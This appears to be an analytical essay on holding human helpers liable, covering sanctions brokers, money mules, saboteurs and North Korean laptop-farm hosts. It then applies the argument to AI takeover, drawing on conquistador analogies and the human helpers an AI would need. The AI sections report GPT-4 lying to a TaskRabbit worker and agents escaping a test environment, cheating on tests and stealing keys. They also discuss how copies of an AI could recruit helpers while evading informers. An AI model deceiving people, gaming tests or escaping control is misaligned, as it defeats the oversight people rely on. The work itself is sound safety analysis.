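Strict liability may still lead the uneasy broker to check. Suppose that asking questions takes $20 worth of her time and always reveals whether the job serves an outsider. If it does, finding out saves her $500, the expected penalty minus the pay. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that it does, asking is worth 0.05 × $500 = $25, slightly more than it costs. If prosecutors had to prove that she knew, she would be better off not asking, because the answers might be used to convict her.

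The eyelash case fits this reasoning. After discovering the problem, e.l.f. began auditing the sources of its materials and examined its suppliers' bank statements. But questioning suppliers helps only if their answers are reliable, and a good cutout gives false ones. Firms sold anonymous shell companies to researchers, which shows how cheaply an outsider can get a respectable name to put on an invoice.

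A firm also has little reason to run checks if the fine for a violation is the same whether or not it does. OFAC therefore treats a serious compliance program as a reason for leniency and may halve the base penalty for a company that reports its own violation. It can be much harsher when a company has missed obvious signs. In May 2026 the Indian conglomerate Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million over gas that a Dubai trader had sold it as Omani and Iraqi. OFAC (2026) concluded that red flags should have alerted the company that the gas was Iranian.

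### Money mules

A money mule moves stolen money through a personal bank account, often for a cut. Recruiters find mules by advertising jobs for "payment processors", by posing as an online romantic partner who needs money forwarded to a relative, or by paying students for the use of their accounts. Someone who signs a contract with a fake employer may believe the job is real, but a student who sells a stranger a bank card and its PIN is unlikely to believe that the stranger simply lacks an account.

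In a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol, police identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters and made 1,013 arrests. Even if everyone arrested was a mule, police arrested fewer than one in ten of the mules they identified. One likely reason is that it is hard to prove that mules knew they were moving criminal money, though police also have limited time and some sympathy for people who were tricked.

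American agencies have sent letters to thousands of suspected mules, warning them that they are moving stolen money. Such a letter gives an honest mule a reason to stop, and it makes it much easier to prove what a mule knew if the transfers continue. But the letter arrives only after some of the money has gone, and the recruiter can look for another mule. The European operation found almost 23 mules for every recruiter, so replacements do not seem scarce.

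Banks may be better placed to stop the money than the mules are. Since October 2024, British rules have generally required banks to repay people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money pays half. If a student who normally spends £600 a month receives £9,000 and tries to send it abroad within minutes, that bank can see this and hold the payment without deciding what the student knew.

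### Saboteurs recruited online

Most of the people Russia has recruited online for sabotage in Europe have known they were doing something illegal. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid for Ukraine. Their organizer, a young drug dealer named Dylan Earl, had offered his services over Telegram to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. He admitted arson and an offense under the National Security Act, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. A jury convicted three of the others of aggravated arson, a charge that did not require prosecutors to prove the men had heard of Wagner.

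Two months after the London fire, a Ukrainian teenager burned part of an IKEA store in Vilnius. His recruiters had promised him €10,000 and a BMW. He must have known that arson was illegal, so lowering the knowledge requirement for the crime of helping a foreign power would probably not have changed his mind. He seems either not to have expected the police to catch him or not to have thought that far ahead, which is consistent with Nagin's research on deterrence.

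The knowledge requirement matters more for the errands that come before a fire. In Poland in 2023, a network recruited largely on Telegram began by putting up posters and later installed cameras along railways that carried aid to Ukraine. Someone paid to hang a poster might think the client is a political crank. An honest recruit should be asking questions once the client wants a camera beside a military supply route. A recruiter can use the small jobs to find people who will do the later ones without asking questions.

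Warnings could help at this stage because the British test depends on what the helper already knew. *A guide to the National Security Act 2023 for security professionals* tells private investigators and other security professionals to establish who their client is and whether the client is part of a foreign power. An investigator who has read it will recognize more of the signs and find it harder to tell a jury that he could not have known. But a teenager looking for quick money on Telegram is unlikely to read it.

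A bill that the House of Commons passed in June 2026 takes another approach. It would let the government designate organizations linked to foreign states, including proxies. According to the UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), some of the bill's provisions would treat designated organizations like foreign intelligence services in prosecutions of people who help them. Prosecutors might then have less need to trace a proxy back to a government. But an intermediary using a false name could still keep a helper from knowing that the proxy was involved.

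### Moving the duty to platforms and banks

Telegram is an obvious place to intervene because one company can see, or could look for, many of the offers. After *Taamneh*, American victims will find it hard to hold a platform liable merely for failing to remove recruiters. A legislature could impose a separate duty to remove them, but recruiters would probably move to other apps, because they only need somewhere to post a message and the users they want already use several.

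Banks have more to lose and are harder to replace. After the December 2023 order, many banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began delaying or refusing Russian payments, including those for ordinary goods. The order worked much as the Treasury's action against Banco Delta Asia had, by making banks afraid of losing access to dollars. The trade continued, with some importers turning to smaller banks that did little dollar business and others paying through intermediaries at extra cost.

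### The objection that it is unfair

Punishing people who could not have known better seems unjust, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that it deters very little. The punishment may also fall on the wrong people. The organizers of Kim Jong-nam's killing went home, while two young women spent about two years in prison on a capital charge. According to Mayer Brown (2023), the Supreme Court warned in *Taamneh* that defining "helping" loosely could make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. *The curious section 3 of the new National Security Act*, a legal commentary, similarly warns that Britain's offense of assisting foreign spies might on its face cover a journalist or a hobbyist who posts information on a website.

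Defenders of strict liability reply that the law already holds people to rules they may not have been aware of, just as a driver who misses a speed limit sign still gets a fine. They add that the victims of a sanctioned weapons program are innocent too, and that an importer can find out where its materials come from far more easily than those victims can. Krook would extend this reasoning to AI by making people hired by AI agents strictly liable when the risks are common knowledge.

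Hall rejects the comparison with driving when the helper is an ordinary person charged with a serious crime. A person who does a favor for a business contact has not chosen to do something plainly dangerous, unlike a person who drives a car or picks up a gun without checking whether it is loaded. Hall suggests that Parliament may need to drop the word "reasonably" or let defendants avoid conviction by showing that they did not in fact suspect.

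The reply is convincing for fines on companies but weak for prison sentences. A company like e.l.f. can hire auditors, spread the cost over thousands of sales and negotiate a smaller fine. But under strict liability, a company's cheapest way to avoid a fine may be to stop serving anyone who looks risky, as banks did with the firms that sent money to Somalia. For individuals, Hall's proposed defense would let some guilty people go free, since a careful recruiter could give every helper an innocent story to tell in court. But those helpers would have to explain why they believed the story, which would be harder the more the job paid per hour.

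## North Korean remote workers and their American hosts, 2020 to 2026

The Americans who help North Korea's remote workers may do it for years from their own homes, whereas money mules and saboteurs often do a single job and never hear from the recruiter again. North Korea has thousands of skilled programmers. Sanctions forbid American companies to pay them, so the programmers apply for remote jobs under other people's names.

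North Korea's remote workers are the closest modern match to the older cases. They can write code, much as Cortés's men could fight, but they need local people to lend them names, addresses and bank accounts. According to a May 2022 US government advisory, summarized in The Hacker News' *U.S. Warns Against North Korean Hackers Posing as IT Freelancers* (2022), most of them were in China, Russia, Africa and Southeast Asia. The advisory estimated that the North Korean government kept up to 90% of their wages, which brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

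### What the hosts supplied

An American company that hires a remote programmer usually ships a laptop to the programmer's home and expects the programmer to work there. For a North Korean worker, an American host receives the laptop, keeps it running and lets the worker operate it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm. Some hosts also receive the wages and send them on, or set up companies that vouch for the workers.

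CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm that works with the FBI, wrote that laptop farms solve "physical, financial, and legal" problems, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). A programmer in northeastern China cannot sign for a package in Ohio, cannot easily open an American bank account, and cannot show a right to work in the United States.

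Recruiters look for Americans who are short of money, as Becker's model would predict. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig 2026) describes the stories recruiters tell them. Some claim to be Chinese or other East Asian nationals who need a temporary presence in the United States, and others say they fled the war in Ukraine. A host who believes such a story knows that an employer is being deceived but may not know that North Korea is involved. Prosecutors have mostly charged hosts with fraud, identity theft and money laundering, which are crimes regardless of whom the host is helping.

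Hosts' first tasks tend to be easy. In Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that hosts get used to the money, are asked for more and end up "in too deep". By then they cannot go to the police without admitting a crime, so they are stuck with their customer, as the Totonacs were with Cortés. The FBI reports that North Korean workers have hired Americans to intimidate people who run laptop farms.

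### Christina Chapman

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, was the first American convicted in these schemes, according to NBC News. She helped North Korean workers get jobs at two foreign companies and 309 American ones, including a television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. The workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans.

IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how she ran the business. She labeled each laptop with the company that owned it and the identity associated with it. She shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She received wages in her own bank accounts and forged signatures on payroll checks made out to the stolen names. Much of the income was reported to the tax authorities in those names, so the victims appeared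 to have earned money they never received.

FBI and IRS agents found more than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023. She pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. That July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

The scheme brought in more than $17 million. The judge ordered Chapman to forfeit about $284,000 that was meant for the North Koreans and to pay another $176,850, the amount she had charged them, according to Fortune (2025). Her fees were about 1% of the revenue.

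### Raids, sentences and sanctions

The Justice Department now has an initiative aimed at domestic enablers. In June 2025 it announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts, 21 websites and about 200 computers. That November, four Americans and a Ukrainian who supplied identities pleaded guilty. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, they had helped remote workers get jobs at more than 136 companies and earned North Korea over $2.2 million.

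More hosts were sentenced to prison in 2026. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* covers Kejia Wang, who supervised at least five other hosts, and Zhenxing Wang, one of those hosts. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* covers Erick Prince and Matthew Knoot, who worked separately.

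| Hosts | Companies | Revenue | Hosts' pay | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 311 | over $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| The Wangs and four others | over 100 | over $5 million | nearly $700,000 | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
| Prince | over 64 | about $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Knoot | at least 4 | over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

The hosts' share ranged from about 1% to 14%. Because the schemes overlapped in time, we cannot tell from these figures whether enforcement has made hosts more expensive. Even at 14%, North Korea could easily have paid them more.

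The largest sweep came in September 2026, when the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. Agents arrested none of the hosts but warned them that they could face criminal penalties if they continued. The FBI chose warnings partly because it wanted to break up the network before prosecutors had time to prepare charges. The warnings also gave hosts a chance to quit, an approach the Viet Cong had found useful with officials of the Saigon government.

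In October the Justice Department unsealed a separate indictment in Ohio against two Americans and ten defendants based in China. Vicens reports in *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown* that the scheme used the identities of 25 Americans, reached more than 70 companies and earned the workers at least $3 million. The indictment also names an alleged recruiter of American hosts, but prosecutors have not charged that person.

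Sanctions are meant for helpers whom American police cannot reach. In March 2026 the Treasury sanctioned six people and two companies connected with North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain. One was the head of a Vietnamese company that had allegedly turned about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans, according to CBS News' *U.S. imposes sanctions over North Korean scheme to use remote workers*. On October 28 the Treasury added ten North Koreans and Russians and a North Korean-run center in Russia. One of the Russians had converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean officials since January 2025. Sanctions can frighten a bank that needs dollars, as in the Banco Delta Asia case, but they probably matter much less to a Russian cryptocurrency dealer.

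Whether hosting is worth the money depends on the chance of prison. If someone offered Knoot's $15,100 would regard 18 months in prison as a loss of $151,000, they should refuse if that chance is above 10%. The real chance is unknown because nobody knows how many hosts there are. CrowdStrike identified about 60 new cases in September 2026, while Prince and Knoot were only the seventh and eighth hosts sentenced in five months. Courts are also slow. The FBI searched Knoot's home in August 2023, and he was sentenced in May 2026.

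### More detection or more activity?

The prosecuted schemes described here earned less than $30 million in total over several years. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts North Korea's revenue from remote workers at nearly $800 million in 2024 alone. That figure is worldwide and the announcement doesn't explain how it was calculated, but it would have to be far too high for the American cases to account for most of the revenue.

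An earlier estimate of the revenue was up to $600 million a year. The rise to $800 million may reflect better information rather than growth, and both figures predate most of the raids. *Hidden In Plain Sight*, an alert by the law firm Holland & Knight on Mondaq, still gave employers the $800 million figure in August 2026. There is no good revenue series to show whether the crackdown of 2025 and 2026 reduced the total.

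The number of workers is just as uncertain. The Justice Department has said that individual workers can earn up to $300,000 a year, so earning $800 million would take at least 2,700 of them. The six workers sanctioned in October 2026 had together earned a little over $750,000 since the start of 2025, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026). That is about $68,000 a year each, and at that rate $800 million would take nearly 12,000 workers.

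CrowdStrike's widely quoted figure is a 220% increase in infiltrated companies over 12 months, which Fortune reports as a spread of the scheme. Some of the increase is probably better detection, because investigators can count only the infiltrations they find, and employers had far more reason to look for them after the 2025 cases. For example, if 1,000 companies had North Korean workers in both years, and investigators identified 50 of those companies in the first year and 160 in the second, the count would rise 220% with no change in the number infiltrated. Meyers nevertheless believes the schemes are becoming more common as well as more complex.

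At least some payments continued after the 2025 raids. SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026) reports that the security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million in payments through a sanctioned North Korean defense company between December 2025 and February 2026. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* (2026) reports that researchers expected the Texas sweep to disrupt the network only briefly.

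### What the workers changed

Organizers have adapted to enforcement most clearly inside the United States. The FBI says they now spread laptops over more addresses so that they lose fewer in each raid (Fakti, *FBI*). They also rely more on front companies. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), Michael Barnhart of DTEX says that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for the workers, and that some workers reach larger targets through subcontractors. An agency's claim to have checked a candidate's background may reassure an employer more than the candidate's own papers would.

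The workers have also begun paying freelancers abroad, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, to apply for jobs and sit interviews. Increasingly, they also pay them to do the job itself for a fraction of the salary. North Korea then profits from the difference between the American salary and the freelancer's pay, but it still needs the American host.

AI has taken over other parts of the work. Officials say the workers use it for résumés, photographs, videos and interviews. Mint's *North Korea’s hacker army*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation, reports that they also write code with ChatGPT, Claude Code and Cursor. AI may increase the demand for hosts, because if it lets one person hold three jobs instead of one, three employers will send laptops.

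Evidence that the workers have moved to other countries is weaker. In July 2026 the United States and ten allies, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, issued a joint alert, according to TAG24's *US and allies issue alert against hiring North Korean IT workers*. But the 2022 advisory had already named Europe and East Asia as targets, so the alert may only mean that more governments are paying attention. *韓国ＩＴ企業に偽装就職*, a Japanese newspaper report by 上田 (2026), describes the first confirmed case at a South Korean company, in October 2026, but a single case could easily be an old practice that had gone undetected. A United Nations report found hundreds of workers in Laos, Cambodia and several other countries, but the 2022 advisory had also listed Southeast Asia.

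North Korea also makes money from cryptocurrency theft, which needs no American hosts. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, nearly eight times the estimated yearly earnings of the remote workers. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. *North Korea's best exploit is your org chart* (Kim 2026) calls the theft the mirror image of a laptop farm, because a fake employer interviewed a real employee. Thefts of this kind were common long before the raids on laptop farms, so the crackdown did not cause them. But even if hosting ended completely, such thefts could still fund the weapons program.

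### Who noticed first

Employers and their security staff have often caught individual workers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one company hired a worker in August 2025 and dismissed him ten days later over logins from China. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* reports that KnowBe4, a cybersecurity company, hired a worker who started loading malware as soon as his computer arrived. Neither company noticed anything wrong until after it had hired the worker.

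The revenue figures suggest that the average job lasted roughly half a year or less. Chapman's scheme earned about $55,000 per company, although The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* describes the jobs as paying six figures. Some employers probably let workers go because they were suspicious, while others may just have been unhappy with the work.

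An employer that fires one worker may not realize that the laptop sat beside 90 others. It took the FBI to uncover Chapman's role. CrowdStrike, which can compare many companies' networks, helped the FBI find the Texas farms. Kim thinks companies miss even the signs they have, because human resources knows the shipping address, finance knows that the bank account has changed, and security knows the login times. She wants one executive to be responsible for combining this information.

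Millions of dollars in wages passed through the hosts' accounts in the Chapman and Wang cases, but the official statements do not say that a bank alerted anyone. A bank may have filed a suspicious activity report, which the law would keep secret. Freelance platforms could also have noticed early, since many of the warning signs in the 2022 advisory concerned accounts on those platforms, but the prosecutions show little sign that they helped.

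### The address was the hardest thing to replace

North Korea could steal names, generate faces, hire interviewers in Nigeria and move money through Vietnam or Russia, but it still needed somebody at an American home to receive a company's laptop there. The FBI's Roman Rozhavsky said after Chapman's sentencing that the scheme could not succeed without willing Americans. The FBI has an interest in stressing this, but his claim is supported by the fact that, after years of raids, the workers were recruiting more hosts instead of learning to do without them.

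Any particular host is easy to replace, however, because millions of Americans have a spare table and an internet connection. No host is a chokepoint as the Jagat Seths were in Bengal. Employers have more control, because they decide where the laptop goes and whether someone must collect it in person. The workers also tried to get jobs at two federal agencies, which WYSU (2025) identifies as Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, but they were generally unsuccessful. Stricter vetting is a likely reason, though prosecutors did not give one.

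In-person checks would not be foolproof, since the workers already pay Americans to stand in for them at interviews and meetings. But a stand-in has to show their face to the people they are deceiving, which is riskier than leaving a laptop switched on. Such checks would also make remote hiring less convenient for employers and harder on honest applicants who live far from an office. Holland & Knight warns employers that their screening must comply with discrimination and privacy law, so they cannot turn away everyone who seems foreign.

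Employers have received plenty of advice, but there is little evidence of how many have followed it. Kim suggests the strictest checks for contractors who handle source code or live systems and lighter ones for people who write marketing copy. That would keep costs down, but Help Net Security reports that researchers have already found suspected North Korean workers in marketing, sales and healthcare jobs.

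## How the argument was carried over to AI, 2020 to 2024

North Korean programmers can do nearly all of an American job from abroad, but they need someone in the United States to keep their work laptop running. An AI agent has a similar problem with any task that requires a body or a legal name. The writers who first compared AI to the conquistadors asked more broadly whether an AI that began with very few resources could take over at all.

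### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) used three conquests to argue that an AI starting in one laboratory, with hardly any money, might not need almost magical technology to overpower everyone else. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade. Afonso is important to the argument because neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

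Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents can occasionally conquer large regions, even if it knows little about the place and is divided by infighting. An AI might therefore need only better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and persuasion, not new physical technology.

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons fully explain the Spanish conquest of Mexico. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, Kokotajlo does not think they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that the Spanish also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Another possible explanation is that Cortés had no old feuds in Mexico, while the neighbors of well-armed Tlaxcalan warriors might have feared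 a Tlaxcalan empire as much as a Mexica one.

Kokotajlo gave allies a larger part in the argument in a short talk in June 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. In his account, the conqueror wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle. Some rivals join without a fight because they expect everyone else to.

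### Are the three cases typical?

History has many conquerors, so anyone can find three who succeeded against the odds. Kokotajlo replies that his three came from the same small region within a few decades, which is unlikely to be chance. He had also predicted, before he heard of Afonso, that there would be a third case. But he was looking for another success, so his search would not have turned up the failures.

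When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that about six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. A good example is the expedition of Hernando de Soto, who had served under Pizarro in Peru and so had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks the other side lacked. De Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and spent three years looking for another Peru before he died. Only about half of his men reached Mexico. They had met many separate chiefdoms but no empire they could take over by capturing its ruler.

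Afonso's record is also more mixed than it looks. He took Goa in 1510 with the help of Timoji, a local privateer who had urged the attack. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, so Portugal never fully closed the old trade route to Egypt.

Jason Sharman, the political scientist who helped run the shell-company experiment, gives European technology much less credit. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019) he argues that Europeans had no general military advantage over Asian and African powers before the industrial age. He thinks the Portuguese kept their ports largely because Asia's great land empires cared little about the sea and tolerated them. He attributes Spanish success more to disease and local allies than to weapons.

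Kokotajlo once conceded that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, because of the role of disease, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. The failures don't refute his main claim that small forces sometimes win, and Sharman's work probably doesn't either. But the failures make it harder to estimate how often a small force would win, which is what someone worried about AI would most like to know.

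### Why the reason for conquest matters

If technology alone explained these conquests, keeping local people from helping the conquerors would achieve little. Commodore Perry's technological advantage let him open Japan with hardly any local help. A society facing an AI with that kind of advantage would do better to spend its money on defensive technology, or on preventing anyone from building the AI.

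If conquest depends on gathering allies, even partial broker denial can work. Suppose an outsider starts with 500 fighters, needs 64,000 and doubles its force with each victory. It needs seven victories. If it wins each battle with probability 80% and a single defeat ends the campaign, it succeeds about 21% of the time. If threats or better offers from the authorities reduce its growth to 50% per victory, it needs twelve victories and succeeds about 7% of the time.

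Cortés's campaign survived a defeat because Tlaxcala took him back. Spanish weapons were one reason Tlaxcala wanted the alliance, so the explanations based on weapons and on local allies overlap. An AI could likewise attract allies by offering something valuable, such as military software or medical discoveries.

Kokotajlo suggests a route to takeover in which people advised by AI defeat people who are not, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The brokers would be presidents, generals and chief executives who think the AI is working for them. This route would be especially hard to block because few people could forbid such leaders to use AI, just as few could have forbidden the Nizam of Hyderabad to use his British troops.

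### Which brokers an AI still needs

| Help | Human outsiders | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Language and information | Interpreters such as Malintzin | Knows the languages; may lack private or recent information |
| Soldiers | Tlaxcalans, Indian sepoys | Needs people or armed machines if it uses force |
| Credit and supplies | The Jagat Seths | Needs accounts, electricity and processors |
| Legal standing | Rulers, licensed merchants, laptop hosts | Needs a person or company to sign |
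| Physical labor | Porters, boatbuilders | Needs technicians, builders and couriers |

The argument changes most on language, because an AI needs no interpreter. During training, it learns the languages of the people it deals with, along with much of their law, history and manners. It may still not know who in an office resents the boss, but it could find out by reading the office's email.

An AI generally cannot own a company, sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name, so it has to have someone do this for it or use a false identity. Kokotajlo expects that an AI takeover would mostly not be military, so the AI might never need soldiers.

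AI needs an enormous amount of physical labor, although most of the workers never deal with it. They mine quartz, make chips, run power plants and replace broken parts in data centers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra debates Lee on how many of these workers AI could do without. Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. She says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal.

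Suppose an AI had openly turned against humanity and could rely only on people who chose to help it. If it needed 10 million helpers out of 8 billion people, one person in 800 would have to agree. If it needed 1,000, one in eight million would be enough, and no penalty is likely to keep the share of helpers below that.

An AI that hides its aims does not need anyone to agree to help it. Miners and power-plant workers already serve it unknowingly by doing their ordinary jobs. They could withhold their labor only by stopping work that everyone else depends on too, so the strongest form of broker denial would also do the most harm to society.

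Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to sustain itself without any people within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They agree that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots and that these robots are not yet very useful. Cotra mainly blames the robots' software, which is improving quickly. Lee blames their hands, their energy use and the cost of repairing them. He also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Someone hired to free jammed machines at a mine in Chile, for example, has to be in Chile.

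Lee also argues that much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook. If they all vanished, he thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge. Lee has the better evidence on the speed of robotics, since he has watched delivery robots and driverless taxis spread much more slowly than seemed likely. But Cotra's argument about defectors does not require AI to be fully independent of people, and Lee accepts that AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks that would still take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse.

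Office automation could reduce the need for brokers before robots do. If software chooses a company's suppliers, approves its invoices and answers its email, fewer employees can notice something odd and refuse.

### Copies, speed and many approaches at once

An AI that gets hold of enough hardware can run many copies of itself, each with the same skills, whereas Cortés could not make a second Malintzin. In the self-replication tests covered by the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a later test in which models copied themselves between computers, though the testers had left weaknesses for them to find.

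An AI can improve its chance of recruiting a helper by running many copies of itself. In the earlier example, an outsider who asked people one at a time had about a 9% chance of finding a helper before being reported. If 30 copies search separately, and a report exposes only the copy involved, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (10/11)^30, or about 94%. Rewards for informers would then be much less effective.

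That calculation assumes the copies fail independently, and they might not. Thirty copies of one model would tend to write similar messages and make similar mistakes, so a bank or platform that caught one could look for the others. The advantage of running many copies depends partly on whether the people receiving the messages tell each other about them.

Speed also favors the AI. The Tokugawa shoguns took decades to build their system of registers and informers, and even Cortés needed two years. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate hearing in September 2026 that agents now work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies therefore use other AI systems to watch the agents.

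### Escaping from the company or staying inside it

Unlike conquerors, who came from elsewhere, an AI starts inside a company's computers. In 2024 researchers disagreed about whether an AI would be more dangerous if it escaped and multiplied elsewhere or if it stayed where it was. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post from that May, argued that people were neglecting the risk of escape. It called for a nonproliferation treaty before AI could survive and spread on its own, because afterward might be too late.

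Skeptics answered that escaped copies would operate at the edges of society with far less hardware than the AI companies, whose own models would keep improving. The more computing power the copies bought, the easier they would be to find. Meanwhile, the companies would be giving sensitive work to other models that might be just as untrustworthy. Those who worried about escaped copies replied that governments might not bother to hunt down copies that seemed harmless, and that small, scattered groups are hard to eliminate completely, as armies fighting guerrillas have found.

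METR analyzed this kind of rogue replication in November 2024. It doubted that authorities could easily shut down rogue copies once they had spread, but gave the threat lower priority than before.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

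METR also found that agents were notably weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and understanding an adversary, the skills Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests and delegated tasks to each other. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and obtained secret keys.

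Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with taking over the AI company. The remark, quoted in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about* (2026), is a personal impression, not a measurement. The agents were trying to pass tests, so the incident is better evidence of their capabilities than of any intent to take over. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) classes the incident as both a break-out and a break-in, but considers full escape and infiltration by an AI insider still hypothetical.

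OpenAI was already supplying its agents with electricity and processors, so they did not need a banker, a landlord or a laptop host. Identity checks at banks would have made no difference at that stage. Only OpenAI's own engineers could have withheld help, and for two months they did not realize what the agents were doing.

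## AI agents that hire people, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's escaped agents did everything on computers, but an agent whose task involves visiting a shop or carrying a package needs a human proxy, a person who acts for it in the physical or legal world. The easiest way to get one is probably to hire a stranger online.

### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known example dates from 2023, when researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to help it get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

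*The TaskRabbit example*, a log by ARC Evals (now METR) of its own test, shows how much the researchers did themselves. They prompted GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 could not use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text. GPT-4 wrote the job description and offered $20. The worker opened the account in about 15 minutes.

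Logging in to the new account required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed giving it to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced this with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and then asked the question about the robot. GPT-4 generated a note that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. The published log contains no instruction to lie. The worker solved a second puzzle, but the page timed out and the researchers stopped.

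GPT-4 came up with the lie while carrying out a plan the researchers had devised. The test is now mostly of historical interest, because agents no longer need that much help. Krook notes that an agent with a login and card details can message workers, fill in forms and pay them by itself. The worker's response is less dated. The worker got suspicious, asked a direct question and believed a false answer, and it would be unrealistic to expect much more checking for $20.

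### How RentAHuman works

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, opened on February 1, 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, software engineer Alexander Liteplo built it in a day and a half and launched it with co-founder Patricia Tani.

An agent can connect to the site through an API, which lets programs send it requests directly, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI agents to outside services. It can search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, or post a task that states the price and the proof required, such as a photo. People apply, and the agent picks one. The payment stays in escrow until the client approves the proof.

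The site first paid workers in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. By September it was paying them through the payment company Stripe and charging clients an 18% fee on top of the task's price, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*.

### Many workers, few jobs

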